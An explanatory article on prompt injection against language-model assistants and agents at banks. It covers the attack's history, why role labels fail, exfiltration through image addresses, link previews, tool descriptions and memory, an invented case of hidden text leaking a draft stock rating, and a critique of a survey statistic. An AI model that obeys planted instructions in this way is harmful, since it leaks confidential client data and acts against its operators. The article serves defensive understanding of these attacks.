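# Prompt injection attacks on deployed language models, and how often financial firms report them

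## What prompt injection is and where financial firms are exposed to it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that reads text and writes text in reply. The attacker gets text into the model's input, and the model follows it as if it were an instruction from the software's operator. Sometimes the result is only a silly answer, but it can also be a leak of confidential data or an action the operator never wanted, such as sending a message or making a payment.

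Banks, insurers and payment companies hold data worth stealing, and many now run language models near the systems that store it. According to one claim, nearly half of financial organisations have already suffered prompt injection attacks against their proprietary information. Checking this figure requires knowing which events should count as prompt injection attacks and where in a financial firm they could happen.

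The standard example is a translation program, which Simon Willison described in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). The developer writes a fixed instruction to translate the following text from English to French, and the program appends whatever the user types. Riley Goodside tried this with OpenAI's GPT-3 model, typing an English sentence that told it to disregard the directions above and give a joke phrase as the translation. GPT-3 printed the joke phrase instead of translating the sentence. Goodside then added a warning to the fixed instruction that the text might contain tricks, but GPT-3 printed the joke phrase again.

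### The parts of a system under attack

Commercial products work much like the translation program, but with more text. When a customer asks a bank's chat assistant about an unfamiliar charge, the bank's software assembles one long text for the model before it replies. The text begins with the system prompt, which contains the bank's standing instructions, such as to be polite, discuss only this customer's accounts, and give no investment advice. The software then looks up the customer's recent transactions and adds them, a step known as retrieval. The conversation so far and the new question come last. The whole text is called the context, and the model cannot reliably tell which parts of it contain instructions it should follow.

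An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search files, send messages or make payments. Exfiltration means moving confidential data to a place the attacker can read, as when an agent emails a customer's balance to an attacker. Showing customers their own balance is not a leak, even if the assistant behaves oddly in other ways.

Prompt injection is direct when the person using the system types the attack, and indirect when the attacker hides it in material the model reads for someone else, such as an email, a web page or a payment reference. Indirect injection is harder for a bank to deal with, because the victim does nothing wrong and the attacker may not need an account there. Someone who sends a customer a small payment can usually write a few words in the reference field, and retrieval may put those words into the model's context the next time the customer asks about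 recent transactions. A direct attacker normally starts with only their own session's access, though careless permissions can make that access extensive.

### How the attack got its name

Jonathan Cefalu of Preamble, an AI security company, reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and called it "command injection". OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble sent more examples the next day and kept the exchange private until 22 September.

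By then the attack had a different name, "prompt injection", which Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog, had proposed on 12 September. A Twitter user had used the phrase in May, but Willison's post popularised it. The name refers to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and badly written software runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but in April 2023 he added a note saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how those models are built.

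The early attacks were mostly pranks. In the week of Willison's post, Twitter users got a recruitment startup's automated account to repeat its instructions, which told it to be positive about remote work. Preamble later wrote in *5 Years of Defending AI and the Vulnerability Class* that the flaw posed no critical threat to customers in 2022, because the models of the time were tightly constrained and cut off from other systems.

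In February 2023, Greshake, Abdelnabi, Mishra and colleagues published *Not what you've signed up for*, the first systematic analysis of indirect injection. They noted that applications had begun to feed models text from arbitrary sources and let them call outside services, so an attacker could reach a user remotely. They classified the resulting threats and demonstrated attacks on their own test applications and on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. The demonstrations established that the attack was feasible but did not measure how often criminals use it.

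### Five things often counted with prompt injection

Surveys and news reports often group prompt injection with events that work quite differently, under a heading such as "AI security incidents". Five of these other events come up repeatedly.

| Event | What happens | Example at a financial firm |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A user gets a model to break its own safety rules | A customer talks a bank's chatbot into explaining how to forge a payslip |
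| Extraction of training data | Someone questions a model until it reproduces records from its training | An outsider's questions bring back an applicant's income from a lender's old loan files |
| Model theft | Someone copies the model, by taking its files or imitating its answers | A rival sends thousands of queries to a credit-scoring model and builds a replica |
| Employees pasting secrets | Staff put confidential text into a public chatbot | A clerk pastes customer records into a chatbot to reconcile them |
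| AI-powered attack | The attacker uses AI as a tool, and the target need not run any | A fraudster clones a finance director's voice and asks the payments desk for a transfer |

Jailbreaks are the hardest attacks to distinguish from prompt injection. A jailbreak gets around the limits a model's maker set on what it will produce, whereas prompt injection replaces the operator's instructions with the attacker's. One message can do both. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit computing security body, combined them as a single answer, "prompt injection or jailbreaks", in the survey behind its report *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026), but listed training-data leakage, model theft and AI-assisted social engineering as separate risks.

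Extraction of training data can look just like a leak through retrieval, since both show the user someone else's record. A firm can cut off retrieval by changing permissions, but a record memorized in training stays in the model until someone retrains or replaces it.

The clerk in the table who pastes secrets is close to a real case. A security chief told the Cloud Security Alliance that staff who did not know their firm's AI policy had shared customer records with a public language model for reconciliation. The security team caught it quickly. This was a confidentiality problem with no attacker, so it counts as a data leak rather than a prompt injection.

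AI-powered attacks are the most likely to distort statistics on prompt injection at financial firms, because banks see so many of them. The Dallas Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, says AI lets people without expertise commit fraud, makes personalised scams more convincing and helps fraudsters reach a large scale within hours. In February 2024 a finance worker at the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call with deepfaked executives, a case that the Cloud Security Alliance report also cites. That fraud did not depend on Arup using a language model, whereas prompt injection requires the victim, or someone acting for the victim, to be running a model that reads the attacker's text.

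### Where financial firms run language models in 2026

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, has some of the broadest figures on how many firms are exposed in that sense. It surveyed 352 financial firms between October 2025 and January 2026, of which 203 were fintechs (technology-based newcomers) and 149 were traditional institutions. Of these firms, 71% were piloting or using generative AI, the category that includes language models. About 81% had at least begun to pilot AI of some kind, but that figure is too broad here because it includes classical machine learning, the statistical scoring behind many fraud alerts and credit decisions. A fraud score computed from amounts and locations contains no instructions for an attacker to override.

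The Cambridge figure for agents was 52%, with 29% of firms in pilots and 23% further along. The Cloud Security Alliance's figure was 62%, which may be higher partly because it counted simple task bots as agents, along with more capable systems.

Both samples probably overrepresent AI enthusiasts. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance warns that participation was voluntary and that firms more engaged in AI may have been more likely to respond. Cloud Security Alliance's *Financial Services Industry Shifts from AI Adoption to Governance* (2026), the press release for its survey, reports 340 responses from professionals whom it recruited through its membership, partner organisations and events. The survey's sponsor, Anjuna, sells software for controlling AI agents. The large share of small firms in the Cambridge sample partly offsets this bias, since firms with fewer than 50 staff used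 agents less than larger ones (47% against 57%). Even if actual adoption is well below the survey figures, many financial firms use AI systems that could be targets for prompt injection.

Most financial firms did not build the model they use. In the Cambridge survey, 63% ran internal workflows on outside companies' models, and 76% used OpenAI's. A weakness in one supplier's model can therefore affect many firms at once, although what an attacker gains from it depends on what each firm has connected to the model.

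The Cambridge figures for particular uses count all kinds of AI, at pilot stage or beyond, so they are a rough guide to where firms use language models. The text that reaches a model varies widely between uses.

Customer support stood at 74%, most of it still in pilots. Direct injection is the obvious risk here because customers type their own text into the assistant. Customers also upload documents that other people wrote, and their account histories contain merchants' names and senders' payment references. A support assistant that can read this material is also open to indirect injection.

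Data and knowledge management, at 69%, includes the internal tools that staff use to query the firm's own documents. Even if only employees use these tools, they can be exposed to prompt injection because a bank's shared drive is full of text written by outsiders, including loan applications, supplier contracts, CVs, brokers' research and forwarded email. These tools also tend to have the most direct access to the proprietary information mentioned in the claim about financial firms. Some banks have given most of their workforce access to general-purpose assistants. The Cloud Security Alliance cites more than 200,000 employees using one at JPMorgan Chase and more than 150,000 staff with access to such tools at Citigroup.

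Software development came to 75% and was the most mature use, with 42% of firms in full deployment. In July 2025 Goldman Sachs gave its 12,000 developers AI agents that can write software on their own, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. A coding model reads open-source libraries, their documentation, bug reports and answers from web forums, nearly all of it written by people unknown to the bank. It may also be able to run commands and see passwords that developers left in the code.

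Agents can read all of the above, along with whatever their tools return, such as a web page, an invoice or the output of another program. Among firms in the Cloud Security Alliance survey that had agents, 63% used them for customer service, 47% for cybersecurity and IT operations, 44% for back-office work and 41% for fraud detection and money-laundering checks. Agents used for fraud and money-laundering checks routinely read material that suspected criminals may have written.

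The harm an injected instruction can do depends largely on whether a person has to approve the next step. Of the firms with agents, 7% gave them no autonomy, 55% kept a human actively overseeing the work, 33% let them act alone in low-risk situations, and 5% let them do so even for critical actions. The last two groups made up a little under a quarter of all the firms surveyed, including those without agents.

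Firms may not know about every model they have, and survey respondents can't report attacks on models they don't know about. In the same survey, 11% of respondents were unsure whether their organisation used agents at all. Commercial software now often includes AI features, and in March 2026 Obsidian Security observed 69,749 interactions between such features and corporate users or data. The Cloud Security Alliance, which cites the figure, says most of these interactions would have gone unnoticed without detection in the browser.

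### Customers' own agents

A bank can also be exposed to prompt injection through models it does not run. Technology companies are promoting agents that shop and pay for their users. Cloud Security Alliance's *Is Financial Services Ready for Agentic Payments* describes agents that compare products, negotiate prices and carry out transactions without human involvement. In its survey, 85% of respondents expected agents to make payments for consumers, and 65% thought this would need a new method of authorisation. Mastercard had opened its agent payment service to all US cardholders by the 2025 holiday season.

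Some customers already use AI agents without waiting for an official service. Major US banks have detected third-party agents operating in customers' online accounts, according to *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, an October 2026 CBS News story based on reporting by Axios. In many cases the customer had given the agent a username and password, against the bank's terms. This is a problem for security teams because the login is correct. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports two industry leaders' view that banks' fraud and identity controls were not designed for software acting as the customer.

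A shopping agent reads product pages, reviews and sellers' messages written by people with a financial stake in what it does next. In September 2026 six banks, including NatWest, Bank of America and ING, warned that such agents could increase scams, fraud and data breaches. According to *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune, one of their worries was that agents might ask customers for card details and enter them directly into websites. The British retailer John Lewis said that agents accounted for 2.5% of searches, up from 0.3% a year earlier.

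If a customer's AI agent follows an instruction planted in a malicious shop page and sends money to a thief, that is prompt injection, and the bank may have to cover the loss. But the attacker never touched the bank's own models or proprietary information, so the theft would not be evidence of attacks on either.

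## How a crafted input makes a model leak data or act against its operator

### One sequence of tokens

A bank's software may store its own instructions, the customer's question and the account records separately, but the language model receives them as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words converted to numbers. From this sequence, the model computes how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Every token in the sequence can affect the result, no matter who wrote it.

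Developers label the parts of the text that a model processes. OpenAI (2025) published the format that its gpt-oss models use, in which special tokens mark where each message starts and what role it has. The five roles are system (basic settings), developer (what most people call the system prompt), user, assistant (the model's own output) and tool (whatever a tool returns). OpenAI ranks them in that order of authority, so a web page fetched by a tool should never outrank the bank's standing instructions. But the labels are themselves tokens in the sequence. They usually shift the model's predictions in the right direction, and the text labelled "tool" shifts them too. The labels therefore can't guarantee that the model follows the ranking, whereas a database with access controls refuses a forbidden request every time, however someone words it.

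Since the architecture doesn't enforce the ranking, model makers try to train it in. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI paper, define the ranking as a rule about sets of replies. Let B₀ be all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that would satisfy the instructions of role i. Working down from the highest role:

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply is in both sets} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

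A lower role can therefore narrow the choices that higher roles leave open, but it can't overrule them. Suppose a bank's system prompt forbids showing customers each other's balances, and a payment reference contains an instruction to show one. The two conflict, so the model should ignore the payment reference. Now suppose the reference instead says to end the answer with a certain web link, and the system prompt doesn't mention links. Read literally, the rule allows the model to follow this instruction. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a stricter standard, under which a model should use tool output as information and never obey it.

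Guo and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5-Mini to follow their rule for ranking instructions. A second model wrote conflicting low-priority messages and revised them until they were likely to work, and a short program checked whether each reply satisfied the higher-priority instruction. Across 16 tests, the model's average score for following the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against human testers who adapted their attacks, it rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the model still failed more than one time in ten. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes the remaining failures as cases where the model internally gives a lower-priority request too much weight.

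Ye and colleagues examined the internal activity of four open models to find out why the role labels fail. They put identical passages of web text behind each of the five labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise from that activity which label a passage carried. Then they put messages that real users had typed to chatbots behind the label for tool output. The classifier gave an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, that the text came from a user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool. If the labels governed how the models represent text, the classifier should have recognised these messages as tool output.

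They also tested whether style causes attacks to succeed. They wrote attacks that imitated a model's own reasoning, which succeeded 61% of the time. When another model reworded the same arguments without the imitation, the success rate fell to 10%. This is good evidence that attackers gain authority by imitating the style of a source that has it. The classifier results are less certain for the models banks mostly buy, because the four models tested had only 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and larger models may distinguish the roles better.

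The software usually picks each token partly at random from the likely ones, so an attack can fail on one attempt and work on the next even if nothing has changed.

### The three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through a model: the model has access to private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can communicate externally. If the model follows a hostile instruction in that text, it can read the private data and send it to the attacker. An email tool can meet all three conditions on its own, since the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the tool can send messages.

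Removing any one condition stops the theft, because the attacker needs the model to have access to private data, read the instruction in outside text, and be able to send the data out of the bank.

Other kinds of damage need fewer conditions. An assistant with no private data can still give customers false information about a fund, and one with no outside connection can still delete records. Blocking all untrusted text would also prevent outsiders from causing these harms, but an assistant that reads no applications, invoices or emails would be of little use to a bank.

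That is why suppliers usually block the routes by which data could leave. In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits the outgoing web requests an attacker could use to collect data. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison praised it for relying on fixed rules rather than an AI model, which an attacker could also fool. OpenAI warns on its help page that an injection in an uploaded file or a stored copy of a web page could still affect the behaviour or accuracy of a reply.

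A bank has fewer options against direct injection. A customer who attacks a chat assistant both supplies the untrusted text and reads the reply, so two of Willison's conditions are automatically met. The bank can only limit which data the assistant can reach, ideally to that customer's own accounts.

### Ways out

The simplest way for a model to leak data is in its visible reply, which is all a direct attacker needs. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, gives the example of a customer service assistant that reveals other users' transaction histories. An indirect attacker normally can't see the reply unless the system sends it to them, as an assistant that answers incoming email would.

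Web addresses can carry data to an attacker who never sees the conversation. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a browser sends a website the full address it is requesting, and that websites commonly log these addresses. An injected instruction can lead the model to write a link to the attacker's website with, say, a client's account number at the end of the address. If the user clicks the link, the number appears in the attacker's log.

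An image removes the need for a click, because many chat windows automatically load images by requesting each one from its address. Link previews also remove the need for a click in messaging apps. PromptArmor, a security company, reports on its *Threat Intelligence* page that apps such as Slack and Telegram request a linked page to build its preview as soon as the AI agent's message arrives.

Checks on which web addresses a model can open need to be very strict. Willison describes a flaw, since fixed, in a tool that wouldn't open addresses the model had composed but would follow links on pages it had already visited. A researcher built a site with links for the letters of the alphabet, and the model spelled out the user's name by following them. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, the company's Safe Url check detects when information from a conversation would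 go to a third party, then either asks the user to confirm or blocks the request.

Tool calls can carry much more data than an address. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* reports Microsoft's example of a finance agent that handles suppliers' invoices. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting models to tools.) The agent uses an outside service to add missing details to invoices, and the model reads the service's description to decide when to use it. Someone edits the description so that it instructs the model to collect data on unpaid invoices and attach it to the next request. The service receives the data, while the user may see the task finish as usual.

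Some assistants save notes about a user in memory and add them to the context of every later conversation. A hostile document can get an instruction into those notes, and the model may follow it weeks later, when the context contains more valuable data. That data usually still has to leave through a reply, an address or a tool call. But if outsiders can read the stored notes, the model only has to save the data there. For example, a contractor with access to a team's shared notebook could read the client details that the model had saved in it.

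### An invented example: the analyst's assistant

Suppose an analyst at an investment bank uses an assistant that can search the research department's files, including unpublished drafts. One draft, due to be published on Thursday, cuts the bank's rating of a listed company, Halden Foods, from "buy" to "sell", and anyone who saw it early could profit by trading on it. On Tuesday the analyst receives an industry report by email, apparently from a small consultancy, and asks the assistant to summarise it and compare it with the bank's own view of Halden.

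The software begins the context with the bank's system prompt, which includes a rule against sharing drafts outside the firm. It then adds the analyst's request and the text of the report. One paragraph of the report is in white letters on a white background. The analyst can't see it, but the software extracts text regardless of colour, so the paragraph reaches the model. It contains an instruction to put the bank's current rating and target price for Halden into the address of an image at the end of the summary. Finally, the assistant retrieves the draft note, which it needs for the comparison. The analyst's own request triggers this search, so the attacker doesn't have to.

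The model might ignore the hidden paragraph. If it follows the paragraph's instructions, its reply contains a good summary and an image the size of a single dot. To display the reply, the analyst's chat window requests the image from the attacker's server, using an address that contains the word "sell" and a number. The few dozen characters that leave the bank contain the part of the draft that matters to a trader.

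*Understanding Generative AI and Prompt Injection Fundamentals*, a guide from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, explains that prompt injection misuses access the AI system legitimately has. In this case, nobody stole a password or broke into a server. The assistant could read the draft because it searched with the analyst's full permissions, and the data could leave because the chat window loaded images from any address on the internet. Few banks need chat windows to do that, so it's the obvious permission to remove. The rule against sharing drafts made the leak less likely but couldn't rule it out, because the rule was only text in the same sequence as the attacker's.

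If the bank blocks outside images, this leak fails. The attacker could instead use the white paragraph to tell the model, for example, to describe Halden's debts as manageable. The summary would then mislead the analyst without any data leaving the bank.

Microsoft's *Detecting analyzing prompt abuse in AI tools* (2026) describes a similar scenario in which a finance analyst receives an ordinary-looking link to a trusted news site. The hostile text is in the link's address rather than on the page, so a careful reader has even less to notice.

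### Harm without a leak

The writer of a document may try to slant a model's summary or assessment of it if they have a stake in the outcome. The standard example is a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Loan applicants, suppliers bidding for a contract and companies seeking a favourable credit assessment have similar motives, and they already send banks documents that a model may read.

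False recommendations can move money directly if software acts on them. Zeng and colleagues describe attackers who put misleading text into news feeds or analysts' reports so that a trading system places the wrong orders. They also count it as prompt injection when an attacker swaps a few letters in a headline for lookalike characters so that the system misses good news about a company. This can cause losses, but the altered headline contains no instruction, so it isn't prompt injection in the usual sense.

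An agent can also take an action that nobody authorised. Microsoft (2025) lists actions performed with the user's credentials among the possible results of indirect injection. In a bank, the agent could approve an invoice, close a fraud alert or change a supplier's account number, and the bank's records would show an authorised employee doing it.

These attacks are probably harder to count than leaks. A leak through an image address leaves an unusual request in the network logs, whereas a slanted credit summary just looks like poor work. A survey about attacks on firms' proprietary information would probably miss the slanted summary.

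### The comparison with SQL injection

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, warned against comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, the database attack it is named after. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the comparison gives developers false hope of a complete fix.

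The fix for SQL injection is a parameterised query, which is a command with a blank for the user's text. The program sends the command and the text separately, which works because a database handles commands and values differently.

A language model has no equivalent of the blank that a SQL query can reserve for data. It only predicts the next token from the text so far, and David C concludes that prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. Developers can train a model to prefer instructions or mark which text is data, but the model still has no built-in separation between the two. Filters that block known attack phrases are even weaker, because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

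David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program tricked into acting for someone with fewer privileges. Developers can usually fix this flaw in other software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises firms to plan for attacks that succeed. If a model can call a tool, the firm should assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to that tool. A firm that can't tolerate that risk may have to do the job without a language model.

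The article also draws a warning from SQL injection attacks, which peaked around 2010, after developers had built databases into many websites without protecting them. It took about a decade of breaches to establish safer habits. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as companies add language models to most of their software.

The argument is convincing about guarantees, but we can't use it to predict how often attacks will succeed. The classifier results of Ye and colleagues show that models learn something about roles, but leave open whether better design or training could make the separation reliable. A model with no guaranteed boundary might still resist nearly every attack. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models in its coding tool. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that the tool could stop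 a malicious software package whose installation looked like a normal step in the work. He has also argued that even 99% protection is a failing grade in security, since attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

David C recommends that banks also enforce the separation outside the model. Ordinary software controls which data the model receives and which of its proposed actions are carried out, so a blocked action stays blocked however persuasive the injected text is. David C quotes a simple version from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model processing a party's text should have only that party's privileges. In the Halden example, the consultancy has no right to read the bank's drafts, so the assistant would lose access to them as soon as it opened the consultancy's report.

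That would prevent the leak, but also the comparison the analyst asked for. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) reviewed many kinds of defences and concluded that every one that prevents a stage of an attack, rather than just making it less likely, significantly reduces usability. More elaborate designs are meant to preserve more usability, for example by having one model handle the user's request and another read the untrusted text. Even perfect separation can't guarantee a trustworthy summary, because some model still has to read the hostile document to summarise it.

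### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues think the comparison with SQL injection also understates the damage. SQL injection mostly affects the database, while prompt injection can affect anything the application has permission to use. They compare advanced attacks to malware and call them "promptware". They describe how these attacks unfold by adapting the "kill chain", a model security teams use to divide a computer intrusion into stages.

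| Stage | What happens | How it could look at the analyst's bank |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Hostile text enters the model's context | The assistant opens the consultancy's report |
| Privilege escalation | The model does something that its training or instructions forbid | It searches a folder of restricted deals |
| Reconnaissance | The injected text leads the model to find out what data and tools it can reach | It lists the shared folders and finds an email tool |
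| Persistence | The instruction survives into later sessions | The assistant saves it as a note about the analyst |
| Command and control | The attacker can change the instruction from outside | The assistant checks a web page every morning for new instructions |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other users or systems | A colleague's assistant retrieves an infected summary from the shared drive |
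| Actions on objective | The attacker gets what they wanted | Draft ratings leave the bank before publication |

Attackers can skip or combine stages, and the leak of the Halden rating needed only a few of them. But command and control depends on persistence, because an attacker can't keep directing an assistant that forgets the instruction after one session. Reconnaissance comes later than in an ordinary intrusion, where attackers study the target before breaking in. The injected text makes the model explore from inside, so the attacker may not need to know in advance which company's assistant will read the text.

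A hostile email left in a mailbox affects the assistant only when a later question causes the software to retrieve it, but an instruction stored in the assistant's long-term memory enters every conversation, whatever the user asks. A bank cleaning up after an attack may therefore need to do more than delete the original document.

Brodt and colleagues applied the model to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 reached four stages, compared with seven of the 12 from 2024 and 15 of the 21 from 2025 and early 2026. (These add up to 22, but the paper's abstract says "at least twenty-one".) No case went beyond five stages, and only two involved command and control through the model itself. Because Brodt and colleagues chose prominent cases and included researchers' demonstrations, the trend is better evidence of what has become possible than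 of how often criminals carry out such attacks.

The number of attacks counted also depends on the definition used. Brodt and colleagues consider initial access complete once hostile text is in the model's context, even if the model then ignores it. If a bank's assistant reads a hostile email and summarises it correctly, the bank has experienced a prompt injection by that standard, but only a failed attempt under the narrower definition, which requires the model to follow the instruction.

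## The claim that nearly half of financial organisations have been attacked

The full claim is that nearly half of financial organisations have experienced prompt injection attacks against their proprietary insights. It sounds like the result of a survey of financial firms, because "nearly half" usually means 45% to 49% and pollsters often ask whether a firm has "experienced" an attack.

Searches found no published survey that supports this claim. They covered banks, insurers and asset managers, figures from 45% to 49%, and the phrases "proprietary models" and "proprietary insights", but turned up only surveys on other questions. A supporting survey could still exist behind a paywall or in a sales presentation, so this doesn't disprove the claim. But the percentage can't be treated as evidence without a known question, sample and date.

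Parts of the claim appear in published sources. In *Generative AI in Financial Institution*, Saha, Rani and Shukla (2025) warn that attackers could question a model trained on a firm's internal data until they obtain client information, trading strategies or "proprietary insights". They discuss this right after prompt injection and call the two closely related, but they are describing training data extraction, and they estimate no rate for either. FINRA also warns of a possibility, that prompt injection at a midsize brokerage could reveal proprietary strategies.

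Figures of nearly half are also easy to find in reports on finance. Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, reports that nearly half of the financial organisations that had incidents involving APIs (the interfaces programs use to exchange data) had four or more such incidents. In the Thales (2026) financial services report, nearly half of respondents saw an increase in AI-generated misinformation and deepfakes. The same page gives a different figure for prompt injection.

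### The closest match

Deep Instinct, a company that sells software for blocking cyber attacks, published the survey that comes closest. It used the polling firm Sapio Research, which questioned 100 security staff at US financial companies in April 2025. All of them worked for firms with at least 1,000 employees, and Sapio invited them by email to fill in an online survey. According to Deep Instinct's *Voice of SecOps Spotlight* (2025), 45% reported that their institution had experienced an AI-powered cyber attack in the previous 12 months. Among those affected, 71% named the theft of sensitive or proprietary data as a consequence, 64% named damage to reputation and 49% financial loss. (SecOps is short for security operations, the daily work of detecting and stopping attacks.)

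Deep Instinct writes of "nearly half (45%)" of financial institutions and mentions proprietary data in the next sentence. A reader who took "AI-powered attacks" to mean attacks on AI, and overlooked the 71% figure, would arrive at something very like the claim. This is only a guess about the claim's origin, since no document connects it to Deep Instinct, and a hurried reader of the Thales page could have made a similar mistake.

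Whatever the claim's origin, the 45% figure doesn't measure prompt injection. In Axios' *Financial sector most susceptible to AI-powered cyberattacks*, Carl Froggett, Deep Instinct's chief information officer, described the threat to finance as a mix of AI-enabled phishing, deepfakes and malware. A bank could suffer all three without ever having installed a language model. Deep Instinct's own article on the financial results doesn't mention prompt injection.

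The true rate of prompt injection among these firms could be lower or higher than 45%. Some respondents may have counted an attack on their firm's chatbot as AI-powered, so the figure may include a few prompt injections. But an attacker can type a prompt injection by hand or hide one in an invoice without using any AI, and a careful respondent would have left those attacks out.

Between March and May 2025, the research and advisory company Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific about both deepfake and prompt attacks. Of these, 62% said their organisations had experienced a deepfake attack in the previous 12 months, while 32% reported an attack on AI applications that made use of the application's prompt. The second question comes close to prompt injection, although it could also cover jailbreaks. The respondents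 came from all sectors, so the 32% can't be used as a rate for financial organisations. The choice of question matters, because presenting the deepfake result as a rate of prompt attacks would nearly double that rate.

Journalists do make this kind of mistake, sometimes in the other direction. PYMNTS's headline *Banks Firm Up Defenses as AI Drives 76% of Cyberattacks* gives 76% as the share of attacks driven by AI, but in the article it is the share of companies that had a security incident involving AI applications or models in the past two years, from research that the advisory firm Kroll commissioned. Deep Instinct also misreported one of its own results. The introduction to its finance article describes deepfake incidents as "surging by 55%", but the finding further down is that 55% of financial respondents reported a rise of any size.

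### How much 100 answers can show

Of the 100 respondents, 45 reported an attack, and 71% of 45 is 32. The percentages for the other consequences also match whole numbers of people (29 of 45 is 64%, and 22 of 45 is 49%), which suggests that Deep Instinct calculated them from the 45 who reported an attack. So about 32 of the 100 respondents reported that an AI-powered attack had led to the theft of sensitive or proprietary data.

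Even if every one of those attacks had been a prompt injection, about a third of firms would have lost such data, well short of nearly half. "Sensitive or proprietary" data also includes things like customers' addresses, which are not proprietary insights, so the number of firms that lost research, trading strategies or models could be much smaller than 32.

A sample this small also leaves a wide margin of error. For a proportion *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is

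$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.45 \times 0.55}{100}} \approx 0.098$$

or about 10 percentage points either way. If researchers drew many such samples and calculated the range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true rate. Here the range runs from 35% to 55%, so "nearly half" could be little more than a third or a clear majority. The 32% has a margin of about 9 points, giving 23% to 41%. The 71% comes from only 45 people, and its margin is about 13 points.

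All of this assumes that Sapio picked its respondents at random from everyone in the relevant jobs. But the people who answer an online business survey are those who are on the pollster's contact list, open the email and find the subject interesting, and someone whose bank has just dealt with a deepfake is more likely to be interested. The effect can be large. Suppose that 1,000 people receive the invitation and 300 of them work at firms that have had an AI-powered attack. If 20% of those 300 reply, but only 10% of the other 700, the pollster gets 60 replies from attacked firms and 70 from the rest, which gives an attack rate of 46% when the true rate is 30%. A bigger sample would reduce the margin of error but not this bias.

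A smaller problem is that Sapio surveyed people, but Deep Instinct reported the result as a share of institutions. That is correct only if every respondent worked for a different company, and the published method doesn't show that they did.

### Whether finance was hit harder than other sectors

In the heading above the 45% figure, Deep Instinct claimed that "dark AI", its term for criminals' use of AI, hits the financial sector hardest. It supported this by calling the figure "significantly higher" than the 38% in other sectors. Axios went further and reported that financial firms were more likely to face such an attack than firms in any other sector.

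The comparison group comes from the full survey. According to Deep Instinct's *Angel or Adversary* (2025), the press release for the main report, Sapio questioned 500 people in seven sectors: finance, technology, manufacturing, retail, healthcare, the public sector and critical infrastructure. The survey month, method and minimum company size match those for the financial results, so the 100 financial respondents are almost certainly part of the 500, which would leave about 400 from other sectors.

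The sources disagree about which organisations the 38% covers. Deep Instinct's finance article and Axios both give it as the rate in other sectors, but Help Net Security's *AI threats leave SecOps teams burned out and exposed* gives it as the rate for all organisations in the survey, including financial ones. Help Net Security is probably right. Axios also gives 43% as the share of firms in other industries that saw a rise in deepfakes, whereas Deep Instinct attributes the 43% to all respondents, so someone confused the two groups in that case. If 38% is the overall rate, about 190 of the 500 organisations reported an attack. Excluding the 100 in finance, 45 of which reported one, leaves about 145 of 400, or 36%.

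The standard test divides the gap between two groups by the amount of random variation to expect if both had the same true rate. With 38% as the rate outside finance, the rate for the two groups combined is 39.4%, and

$$z = \frac{0.45 - 0.38}{\sqrt{0.394 \times 0.606 \times \left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{400}\right)}} \approx 1.28$$

Statisticians conventionally call a gap significant when *z* is above 1.96, which means chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time. The table shows the results for both readings of the 38%.

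| Meaning of the 38% | Attacked outside finance | Gap | 95% range for the gap | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in other sectors | 152 of 400 (38%) | 7 points | −4 to +18 | 20% |
| Rate among all 500 | 145 of 400 (36%) | 9 points | −2 to +20 | 11% |

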